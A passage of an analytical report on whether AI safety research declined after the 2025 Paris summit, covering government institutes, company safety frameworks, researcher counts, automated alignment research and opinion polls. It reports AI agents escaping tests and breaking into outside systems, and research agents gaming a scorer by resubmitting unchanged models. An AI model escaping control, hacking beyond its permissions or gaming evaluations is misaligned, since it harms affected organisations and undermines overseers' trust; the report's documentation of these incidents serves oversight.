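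OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the £27 million pool, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*. Microsoft contributed an undisclosed sum, and Manifund found no published breakdown by funder, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the pool comes from British taxpayers. OpenAI's contribution accounts for nearly half of the pool's growth since the launch, so that growth is better evidence that UK AISI can raise money than that the government is willing to spend it.

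The companies' money threatens independence less here than a direct grant to a university would, because the companies share influence with governments and charities, and an expert board that includes Yoshua Bengio advises on the work.

UK AISI also runs a smaller programme, the Challenge Fund, which has £5 million for grants of up to £200,000. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* described the fund's subjects as AI misuse and the protection of critical systems from failure.

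### Nvidia's computers

In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia pledged $250 million worth of computing over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* linked the timing to closer scrutiny after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed rogue behaviour by their agents.

Nvidia values its pledge of computing time at $50 million a year, a large sum compared with UK AISI's budget of roughly $80 million. But computing time cannot pay researchers' salaries. Nvidia's cloud partners will supply the access, so the donation also brings users to Nvidia's products.

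Most of the pledged computing will go to the wider British safety and security community. Nvidia reserved part of it for Imperial College London and for two new laboratories led by Oxford and University College London. Some of these groups' work is ordinary AI research. The University College laboratory, for example, explores new open-source designs for AI systems, and Imperial's share will cover robotics. How much the pledge adds to safety research will depend on who gets the rest and how strictly Nvidia interprets its condition that the computing be "dedicated to agentic safety and security research".

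### The American centre

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called the new body "Pro-Innovation" and "Pro-Science". CAISI remained part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory, but its mandate changed more than its British counterpart's. Lutnick made it the AI industry's main point of contact in government and, as Kraus noted, told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

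In March 2026 NIST (2026) gave CAISI five areas of focus: spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Studies of whether models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested could fit under secure deployment, but a director could drop them without neglecting any of the five areas.

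On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and CAISI changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the two terms have the same legal meaning for now.

Neither institute's funding changed when it was renamed. CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, raised the amount available to CAISI in 2026 to about $15 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July 2026 that UK AISI had almost six times as much money as CAISI,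 even counting the loan, and more than three times as many staff.

Both parties in Congress and the administration want CAISI's budget to rise. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the current budget at $11 million and the administration's request for 2027 at $28 million. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, has a bill that would make the centre permanent and provide $20 million a year, though he thinks it will eventually need closer to $100 million. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told him at a hearing that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", because the people it needs can earn far more in industry. But these were proposals, and in November 2026 the allocation was still $10 million.

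CAISI kept working with the resources it had, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. That month it announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers often give it versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that its staff can test what the models can do when they don't refuse requests.

CAISI's troubles in 2026 were political. In April the White House removed its new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. His successor resigned within months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. In June, according to Transformer, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, wants more government work on AI safety, but *Staff at the US center for AI safety*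 (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, confirmed that publication had ceased and that members of Congress were asking why.

According to the same report, officials at the centre were asked to report informally to a White House office. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a news report that three senior officials would move there. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others expect the centre to gain influence and perhaps money from being closer to the president. Earlier in the year, the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's technology days before the administration restricted the company's Mythos and Fable models, but its results had little effect on the decision.

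### Cuts to American science

Cuts to the agencies that fund or house safety research could also hurt that research, even if CAISI keeps its own allocation. The administration asked Congress to cut NIST's fiscal 2026 budget by $325 million, more than a quarter. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported that a House panel rejected the cut and proposed an increase.

Congress eventually gave NIST $1.85 billion, a rise of 60 per cent, but about $663 million of the total was for local and outside projects that members of Congress had selected. NIST's laboratories, which do the research, got $843.9 million, down from $857.2 million. NIST planned to protect funding for emerging technologies and cybersecurity and cut other areas instead (NIST, 2026).

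Congress also protected AI work by name. Its instructions, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*, required "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and allowed "up to" $10 million for CAISI. CAISI had the weaker guarantee because its amount was a maximum rather than a minimum. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), members of the House urged the appropriations committees to fully fund NIST's AI testing and evaluation the following year.

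The proposals for 2027 are harsher. The administration requested $729.2 million for the laboratories and a House panel proposed $725.4 million, either of which would be a cut of about 14 per cent. But the administration's request included $17 million more for AI, all of it for CAISI. Under these plans, NIST's work in chemistry and physics is at greater risk than its AI evaluation.

University researchers are more exposed because many depend on the National Science Foundation (NSF). In *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, Kovac (2026) reported from a House hearing that overall federal research funding will fall in 2027 under the administration's plans. The $5 billion is for using AI in science, not for making AI safe.

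It is hard to say how much this decline will affect safety research. A smaller NSF budget could mean fewer doctoral students in machine learning groups that do some safety work, and the loss would not appear in any budget line. The NSF's programme on safe learning systems was planned to last only two years, so a gap after 2025 would not by itself prove a cut. Philanthropists could easily replace a programme of that size, but they would find it much harder to replace the general computer science funding used to train the people they want to hire.

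### Other governments and the network

In autumn 2024 the United States announced an international network of AI safety institutes, whose members included Australia, France and the European Union. Japan, Canada and South Korea had also announced plans for their own institutes. Within months of the Paris summit, the network's British and American members had dropped "safety" from their names.

Cooperation continued on a smaller scale. When Kraus wrote in August 2025, several institutes were still testing models together, and Britain and Canada had recently signed a memorandum of understanding, but he considered such examples "increasingly the exception". Since then, Australia's institute has joined Canada's in backing the Alignment Project, and some of the cooperation has moved from the network into a shared fund. The British and American institutes have also agreed to share research and testing,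 but Transformer found the British institute more adept at the work.

There is less evidence for Asia, and more of it concerns policy than funding. Japan passed a law to promote AI research and use, and some commentators described South Korea's new law as far friendlier to innovation than the EU's. Neither law shows that an institute lost support, because a government can encourage its AI industry and fund safety tests at the same time. Kraus counted the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of global priorities for AI safety research, among the government-backed efforts that survived the change of mood.

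The European AI Office is hard to compare with these bodies because it is mainly a regulator. It supervises the most capable models under the EU's AI Act, and a count of researchers would leave out most of the people it hires to do this, even if their work made AI safer.

### Did "security" narrow the work?

Some critics thought the new British name signalled a turn towards defence. The AI Now Institute, an American research group often critical of the AI industry, objected to UK AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) argued that the government was turning its attention to military and intelligence uses of frontier AI, where the technology's own vulnerabilities could endanger national security. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the new remit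 "a significant departure" from the institute's original one.

The worry behind these objections is that an organisation focused mainly on adversaries might stop looking for failures that no adversary causes, such as a system that pursues the wrong goal.

The institutes' defenders replied that the work had hardly changed. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the British institute, said its focus "from the start has been on security". When the American institute became CAISI, MacKenzie welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Obernolte said in MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* that the body had kept "many of the same functions" under both presidents. All three had reasons to stress continuity, since Hogarth was defending his own organisation and the other two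 wanted Congress to keep supporting CAISI.

Grants are better evidence of UK AISI's priorities than anyone's description, and they suggest that the new name did not narrow its interests to criminals and hostile states. Its largest known grant programme since the renaming, the Alignment Project, funds alignment research and has more than five times as much money as the Challenge Fund, which emphasises misuse and national security. UK AISI also spent a year raising money for game theorists, which would be strange if its interests had narrowed in that way.

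UK AISI's testing focuses more on conventional security. Transformer noted that OpenAI and Anthropic listed several vulnerabilities UK AISI had found in documents published with their recent models. Finding ways past a model's safeguards mainly helps prevent misuse. This is still AI safety research, which covered misuse well before the institute's renaming.

The critics have a stronger case about the United States. CAISI's most prominent report after the renaming compared the Chinese company DeepSeek's models with American ones and considered the implications for national security. That is useful, but it is as much about a rival as about safety. The same documents from OpenAI and Anthropic listed no vulnerabilities found by CAISI, although the centre may have reported some privately.

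NIST's AI Safety Consortium, a forum of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations, lost "safety" from its name in May 2026, but FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* listed task groups on risks and impacts, chemical and biological security, and the bias of generative tools. Bias, which the British institute gave up, therefore remained on the agenda of an American body under an administration that campaigned against "woke AI". The consortium has published no records of its meetings or results under either name, so it is impossible to tell whether the new list changed anything.

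Renaming may even have protected the American centre. Kraus explained that some Republicans had come to suspect "AI safety" was a cover for left-wing social policy, and an office with those words in its name would have been an easy target in 2025. Under its new name, it gained a Republican sponsor in Congress and a request for more than twice its budget. Its new mandate, though, gives safety no special place, and CAISI stopped publishing in June 2026. Its staff may be testing models as carefully as before, but researchers elsewhere can no longer check their results or build on them.

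## Did companies and researchers move away from safety work?

AI companies have retreated from some of their safety promises, but there is little sign that they have given up safety research. Twelve of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments have published a safety framework, and that number has not changed since late 2025. Four leading developers have weakened their pledges to pause if a model becomes too dangerous. The best counts of safety papers and researchers show growth, but they end in 2022 and 2025 respectively, so they cover little of the period after the Paris summit.

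### Who published a framework

Four months after the Seoul summit, only four companies had a safety framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the start-up Magic (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*). METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, keeps a running list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Around the time of the Paris summit, it included eleven companies, although xAI had published only a draft. Ten of them were among the sixteen companies that signed in Seoul, and the eleventh, Magic, joined later.

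The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, checked whether each of the sixteen companies had done everything it had agreed to by 10 February 2025, the day the summit opened. Six had, four had partly done so, and six had fallen short, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. The Midas Project's press release, published by Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), reported that Anthropic got the best grade, a B-, and that six companies got an F. Meta and xAI had each published something but missed part of what they had promised.

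Little has changed since. By December 2025 METR listed twelve companies with frameworks, because Nvidia had published one and xAI had replaced its draft. Six signatories had published nothing: Mistral, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and the Chinese companies Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its own devices. That makes eight signatories that had not kept the promise, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) gives the same total, including all three Chinese companies. In September 2026, Zhu still found only twelve developers with a framework (*Silent Revision*, 2026).

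Seven companies published in the about five months before the deadline, and one in the year and a half after it. This fits the view that the Paris deadline pushed companies to publish, but it isn't conclusive, because the most willing companies had already published and several of the remaining eight do not build frontier models. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) are the most important companies that have not published.

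### What the frameworks are worth

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve documents on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

Companies most often fell short in specifying how much risk they would accept. A nuclear regulator can set a maximum yearly probability for a serious accident, and inspectors can check whether a plant meets it. AI companies mostly wrote that a risk must not be "severe" or must stay "acceptable", and none scored above 25 per cent on this point. Most scored near zero on looking for dangers that nobody has yet identified. On loss of control, companies tended to describe research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they already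 had.

Stelling and her co-authors work or worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit, and one of them is Siméon Campos, who helped write the original warning of a winter. Their criteria build on his earlier work, so a low score partly reflects his view of what a good framework contains. They admit that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But they calculated that a company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The difficulty of the science is therefore probably not the only reason for the low scores, particularly in governance, where seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit even though other industries offer ready models.

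The other main assessment is Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts graded nine companies on research, governance and other practices as well as frameworks. Anthropic got a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek failed. No company did better than C- for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. Every company got a D or an F in that category in the previous edition (Fortune, 2025), but one slightly better top grade from a panel of volunteers is too little to call an improvement. The grades were also unlikely to be generous, because the institute campaigns on AI risk and the panel included Stuart Russell, who had condemned the draft Paris statement.

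The panel's most serious finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold, even though they published longer and more detailed safety frameworks in the same period. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

Zhu compared successive versions of seven companies' frameworks, commitment by commitment, looking for changes that altered what a company had to do. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed in this way, 230 (75 per cent) became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. For example, Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI that substantially accelerated AI research, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024 rates. The later version kept "substantially accelerating" but dropped the number and the dates, and the company announced that it had "sharpened" its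 definitions.

The 75 per cent excludes the 173 new commitments Zhu found. Adding those to the commitments that became stronger gives about 250 changes for the better, slightly more than the 230 for the worse. But his figures give every change equal weight, and a new promise to publish a report may matter much less than an old promise to stop. Another weakness is that no human other than Zhu coded the changes. Language models made by Anthropic helped with the first round of coding and did all the independent checks.

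His results nevertheless make it difficult to blame Paris for the weakening, which was already under way. When Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024, four months before the summit, it weakened, removed or moved 47 of the 57 existing commitments it changed (82%). In the February 2026 revision, it did so with 56 of 60 (93%).

The frameworks now have some legal force. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to maintain one and send each update to the AI Office. California requires large developers to publish theirs and to justify any material change within thirty days. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can face a fine of up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. The risk of a fine gives companies a reason to keep their commitments, but also to make weaker ones. There is no sign yet that the incentive to weaken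 commitments is the stronger of the two, since 78 per cent of changes weakened a commitment before the Californian law took effect in January 2026 and 72 per cent did afterwards.

### Retreats and pauses

The best-known retreat from safety research came well before the Paris summit. In July 2023, OpenAI created a Superalignment team and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024, the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike complained publicly that the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety. That October, OpenAI also disbanded its AGI Readiness team when Miles Brundage, who led it, left.

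These closures were losses for safety work at OpenAI, but less clearly for the field. OpenAI moved the remaining Superalignment researchers to other teams. Leike went to Anthropic to continue similar work, and under this report's test a researcher who takes a safety job elsewhere does not count towards a winter. OpenAI has since become the largest known corporate contributor to the Alignment Project, and the Future of Life Institute's panel ranked it first for risk assessment in 2026, partly because of its work with outside testers. However, OpenAI gave up a protected team with its own claim on computing power, and researchers without that protection may find it harder to get computing power when a product launch is close.

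Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the oldest of the frameworks, had committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, version 3.0 dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The case for the change is that if a careful company stops alone, careless ones may take the lead, and the careful company would then have less influence over how everyone builds AI. This is a serious argument if the rivals really are close behind and less careful. But every leading company can make the same argument about the others. If they all wait for a comfortable lead before they pause, none will, since at most one can have such a lead at a time. The pledge was valuable partly because it did not depend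 on what other companies did.

Anthropic publicly explained at length why it had loosened its unilateral commitments, but Zhu found that its account omitted 27 of the 86 material changes. One of the omitted changes removed a promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

Six months later, both companies paused some of their work anyway, after their AI agents broke into outside systems. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic wrote in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. That month it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. In September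 OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026).

| Date | Event | Research or conduct? |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI dissolves its Superalignment team | Research |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause without adequate safeguards | Conduct |
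| August 2026 | Anthropic moves about 150 product engineers | Mostly conduct, with perhaps some security research |
| August 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training | Conduct |
| September 2026 | OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models | Conduct |

I use "conduct" to mean how a company builds and releases its own models, not its research into making them safe. Only one of these events was a cut to research, and it happened nine months before the Paris summit. The others matter a great deal for whether AI is safe, but a company can break all its promises about releases while doubling its alignment team, or keep them while shrinking it.

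The 150 engineers may not all be doing safety work. Protecting a model's files from theft is safety work in a broad sense, but keeping a chatbot from crashing isn't. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many of the 150 do each kind of work or how long they will stay in those jobs.

The pauses may have interrupted some safety research. Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations, and OpenAI's September pause covered evaluation as well as training. Pausing evaluations was sensible because some of the agents had escaped during tests, but it means the pauses are not straightforward evidence against a retreat from research. The pauses also came after the damage, and each company decided for itself when to stop. They show that companies will sometimes stop without a pledge, but not that a pledge would have made them stop earlier.

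Some new research followed. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests of the same behaviour, including a deliberately faulty hacking exercise in which a model can solve the task only by attacking something off limits, and passes if it gives up.

### Papers, researchers and newcomers

The best-known count of AI safety papers comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University. *The state of global AI safety research* (2024) counted about 30,000 published between 2017 and 2022, using software to identify them in a large database of scientific publications. The yearly number roughly quadrupled over that period, but safety still made up only about 2 per cent of all AI research.

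These data end more than two years before the Paris summit, so they can only provide a baseline for judging whether a winter followed. They also use a broad definition of AI safety research. The few hundred people then working full-time on AI safety could not have written anywhere near thirty thousand papers in six years, so most must have come from academics who also work on other things.

The most useful estimates of how many people work on AI safety are by Stephen McAleese, an independent researcher. He lists the organisations in the field, estimates the full-time staff of each, and adds them up. For 2022 he estimated about 400 people, with 300 in technical research and 100 in other work such as governance. His *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, published in September 2025, put the total at about 1,100, with 600 in technical research and 500 in other work.

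Both estimates come from the same person using much the same method, so they are easier to compare than most. Technical research doubled in three years. The fivefold growth in other work is less certain, because it is unclear what counts as governance and he may have found organisations in 2025 that he had missed earlier. His method also misses many academics, who may supervise a safety thesis one year and none the next. Outsiders can only guess at the size of safety teams within large companies.

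McAleese made his second estimate about seven months after the Paris summit, and most of the people he counted had probably been hired before the summit. A staffing winter would require two falling counts in a row, and the only count since the summit is much higher than the one before. A fall in 2026 would be surprising because philanthropists were paying established groups to double or triple their staff that year, but nobody has yet published a comparable count to rule it out.

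Evidence about newcomers is even more limited. Training programmes report their own applicant numbers, but people often apply to several programmes in the same season, so adding the numbers together would count some people more than once. Applications can also rise for reasons other than interest in safety, such as a programme doubling its stipend or a bad year for graduate jobs in software.

The nearest substitute is the number of grant applications. Small grantmakers had far more applicants in 2026 than they could fund, which suggests that many people still wanted to join or stay in the field. But there is no comparable figure for 2024, so this doesn't show whether demand grew.

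Counts of papers, staff and applications cannot be combined into one trend. Comparing the observatory's 2022 figures with McAleese's for 2025, for example, would make the field seem to have shrunk from thousands of authors to 1,100 people.

### Billions for "safe superintelligence"

After leaving OpenAI, Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. The company says it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026), drawing on a report in The Economist, reports that the company raised $1 billion within four months and that a later $5 billion investment from Nvidia brought its total to $8 billion.

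That is more than four times the highest forecast of total AI safety philanthropy for 2026. Counting it as safety funding would make the field look well funded, and one company's bad funding round could then look like a funding winter. But excluding it might leave out some of the most talented alignment researchers in the world.

There is good reason not to count most of the $8 billion as safety funding. The company says it intends to advance AI capabilities while keeping safety ahead of them. A superintelligence is by definition more capable than any existing system, so even a scrupulous company would have to spend heavily on capabilities to build one. Some of the money may pay for excellent safety research, but the company has not said how much.

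A reasonable rule is to count as safety funding, whatever the company is called, only work that it would still need to do if somebody else were building the model, such as testing the model or studying how it reasons. Defenders might reply that safety work can't be separated from building the model, because a safe design has to be part of the system from the beginning. They may be right about the engineering, but by the same argument every dollar that Anthropic or OpenAI spends on a new model would count as safety funding, since both companies also say they are building safe AI.

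The same caution applies to the wider group of "neolabs", research companies founded by well-known scientists who left the large developers. The Economist counted 29 in two years, with $23 billion between them. They include Thinking Machines Lab, founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, to build AI that extends human will and judgement. Fewer than 35 per cent had a commercial product, and only slightly more than half had published any code. With so little published, outsiders cannot tell how much they spend on safety and how much on capabilities.

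The neolabs could still affect safety research by competing for researchers. Someone who moves from an alignment team to a start-up with "safe" in its name may continue the same work or start building the product, and a headcount would probably be the same in either case.

### When software does the research

Headcounts also become less informative as AI systems take over some of the work. Anthropic is trying this because AI models already help to build their successors, and alignment research may fall behind without similar help, according to its *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). Its *Alignment Science Blog* described an early success that spring, in which AI agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one.

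A larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), followed in August 2026. It covered ten faults that public tests can already measure, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions, and obedience to disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a method, wrote it up as a short paper, and used it to train a small open model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result. The copies could see one another's results on a shared forum before trying again.

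To guard against false success, the researchers did not let the agents copy behaviour from a stronger model. They also rejected any method that made the trained model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, and hid one test for each fault from the agents. The top method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden tests. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

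For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reported that on deception the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, compared with 20 per cent for the people.

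The comparison favored the agents, which could revise their ideas repeatedly, while the people had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 attempts on each fault, against about four human ideas. A researcher who could try 150 ideas would do better too. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. More surprisingly, they found that agents did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own direction.

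A monitor also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result. The monitor was itself a Claude model and might have missed cheating that was better hidden.

The study matters for measuring the field because the agents were much cheaper than human researchers. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips for training, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for the full 48 hours cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight-hour day. A laboratory could therefore cut its staff and still test many more ideas than before. Under this report's definition, the fall in staff would count towards a winter even though the amount of research had risen.

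Counting experiments instead of people would risk the opposite mistake. Safety research would appear to grow very fast, when most of the growth might be minor variations on known methods. In the work on flattery, for instance, 98 per cent of the agents' methods used essentially the same technique.

The agents also depended on people to decide what to measure. They could work on deception because somebody had already built a test for it, but they could not make progress on a fault that nobody had noticed or could score. Chen and colleagues cite a warning from Aleksandr Bowkis, Geoffrey Irving and others that automated research becomes dangerous on problems like these, because human judges may not notice when it goes wrong. If the warning is right, the useful figure is the number of people who find new faults and design tests for them, but no existing headcount reports it separately.

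## Did the public and politicians lose interest?

The American public stayed concerned about the dangers of AI after the Paris summit. Four months later, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI, almost the same share as the summer before. In 2026 opinion grew more negative on several other measures, and by September nearly three in four people were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Politicians lost interest more than the public did. President Trump tried to stop states from regulating AI, and the European Union postponed some of its rules. Political attention returned in the second half of 2026, but mostly as demands for rules, job security and fewer data centres.

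### From Paris to early 2026

Small changes in the wording of polls about AI can produce large changes in the answers. In March 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 55 per cent of American adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In May, Gallup and Bentley University found that nearly 40 per cent thought AI does more harm than good. Opinion almost certainly did not improve by 15 points in two months. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five such surveys for the website Our World in Data and found that many people choose a middle answer when a pollster offers one, as Gallup did. Finding a trend requires a question that the same pollster has repeated in the same words.

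The most useful repeated question comes from Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally excited and concerned. It asked Americans this in August 2024, six months before the Paris summit, and again in June 2025 and June 2026, according to its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). The table shows the answers alongside those to other repeated questions.

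| Question and pollster | Before Paris | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) | 51% (August 2024) | 50% (June) | 52% (June) |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years (Pew) | 64% (August 2024) | – | 71% (June) |
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac) | – | 44% (April) | 55% (March), 53% (September) |
| AI does more harm than good (Bentley-Gallup) | – | 31% | Nearly 40% (May) |
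| Concerned that AI could end humanity, liberals (YouGov) | 42% (2023) | – | 61% (September) |
| Concerned that AI could end humanity, conservatives (YouGov) | 45% (2023) | – | 44% (September) |

Pew's main figure, the share of people who are more concerned than excited about AI, has changed little since 2023, by about the poll's margin of error. The only large change came earlier, when it rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent the following summer, during ChatGPT's first months. The Bletchley Park summit took place after that rise, so it can't have caused it, and the Paris summit didn't reverse it.

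Pew's results don't look like the fading interest that Downs's cycle predicts. But Pew measures how people feel about AI, and someone can stay worried about AI for years while rarely thinking about it. The question also covers every use of AI in daily life, so a parent worried about cheating at school and a researcher worried about engineered viruses would give the same answer.

Although the total held steady, concern also moved in opposite directions in two age groups. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* shows that the concerned share of adults under 30 rose from 39 per cent in 2024 to 47 per cent in 2025 and 55 per cent in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 56 per cent to 52 and then 47. Samples for single age groups are small, so changes of a few points could be due to chance, but the 16-point rise among adults under 30 is too large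 to be explained that way.

The Bentley-Gallup survey offers the best evidence that public worry about AI eased for a while. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reported that attitudes had improved for two years before they worsened in 2026. The Paris hosts could have cited this poll if they were betting that people had grown tired of warnings, but the improvement started before the summit and lasted only until the next survey.

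Concern about AI was also still bipartisan. In June 2025, 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about its use in daily life, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. They differed widely in whether they trusted the United States to regulate it.

### The public turns in 2026

The share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 percentage points between April 2025 and March 2026. That is more than three times the margin of error of the March poll, which surveyed 1,397 adults by phone. The Bentley-Gallup figure rose by almost as much.

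One possible reason Pew's figure stayed flat over the same period is that its question can't show whether people who were already concerned have become more so. A person who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2025 and badly frightened a year later would give the same answer both times. Quinnipiac asks people to weigh harm against good, which may pick up those who were uneasy before and have since decided that the harm outweighs the good.

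Worry about jobs probably explains much of the change. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reported that the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56 to 70 per cent between the two Quinnipiac polls, a bigger increase than in general pessimism. Among the youngest adults it was 81 per cent. The share of people with jobs who feared that AI could make their own job obsolete rose from 21 to 30 per cent. Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026), which covered technology in general, reported a similar figure of 27 per cent, up seven points in a year. Most workers still didn't expect to lose their own jobs.

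Later events brought AI safety onto front pages. Over the summer of 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, and other cases of agents acting without authorisation became public. In September a researcher at Anthropic publicly quit because he feared that AI might wipe out humanity. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of that within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

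In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 69 per cent had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. That is a high figure for a story about technology policy, but it comes from one poll about one story. Counts of news articles, internet searches or legislative speeches, made the same way since 2024, would be a better test of whether attention grew.

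The news seems to have changed general opinion very little. In September, 39 per cent of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative impact on society, the highest share since the pollster began asking in March. But that was only three points above August, and the difference may be due to chance. On Quinnipiac's question about harm, the figure was 53 per cent in September, compared with 55 per cent in March. Most of the growth in negative opinion therefore came before the incidents, when people were worrying about work.

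There is less evidence from other countries. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* described rising worry in Britain after a week of warnings in September. That month, the British firm Public First polled more than 2,000 people in each of six countries for Politico. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, a Ukrainian report on the results, puts support for pausing the development of more powerful AI at between 45 and 51 per cent in Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada, France and the United States. Between 31 and 40 per cent wanted development to continue. The range of support for a pause is strikingly narrow given how different these countries' AI industries are, but without an earlier poll for comparison, the results don't show whether support is rising or falling.

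### How many people fear extinction?

The most dramatic recent figure comes from Quinnipiac University's poll of 30 September 2026, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, in which 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The poll found that 25 per cent were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

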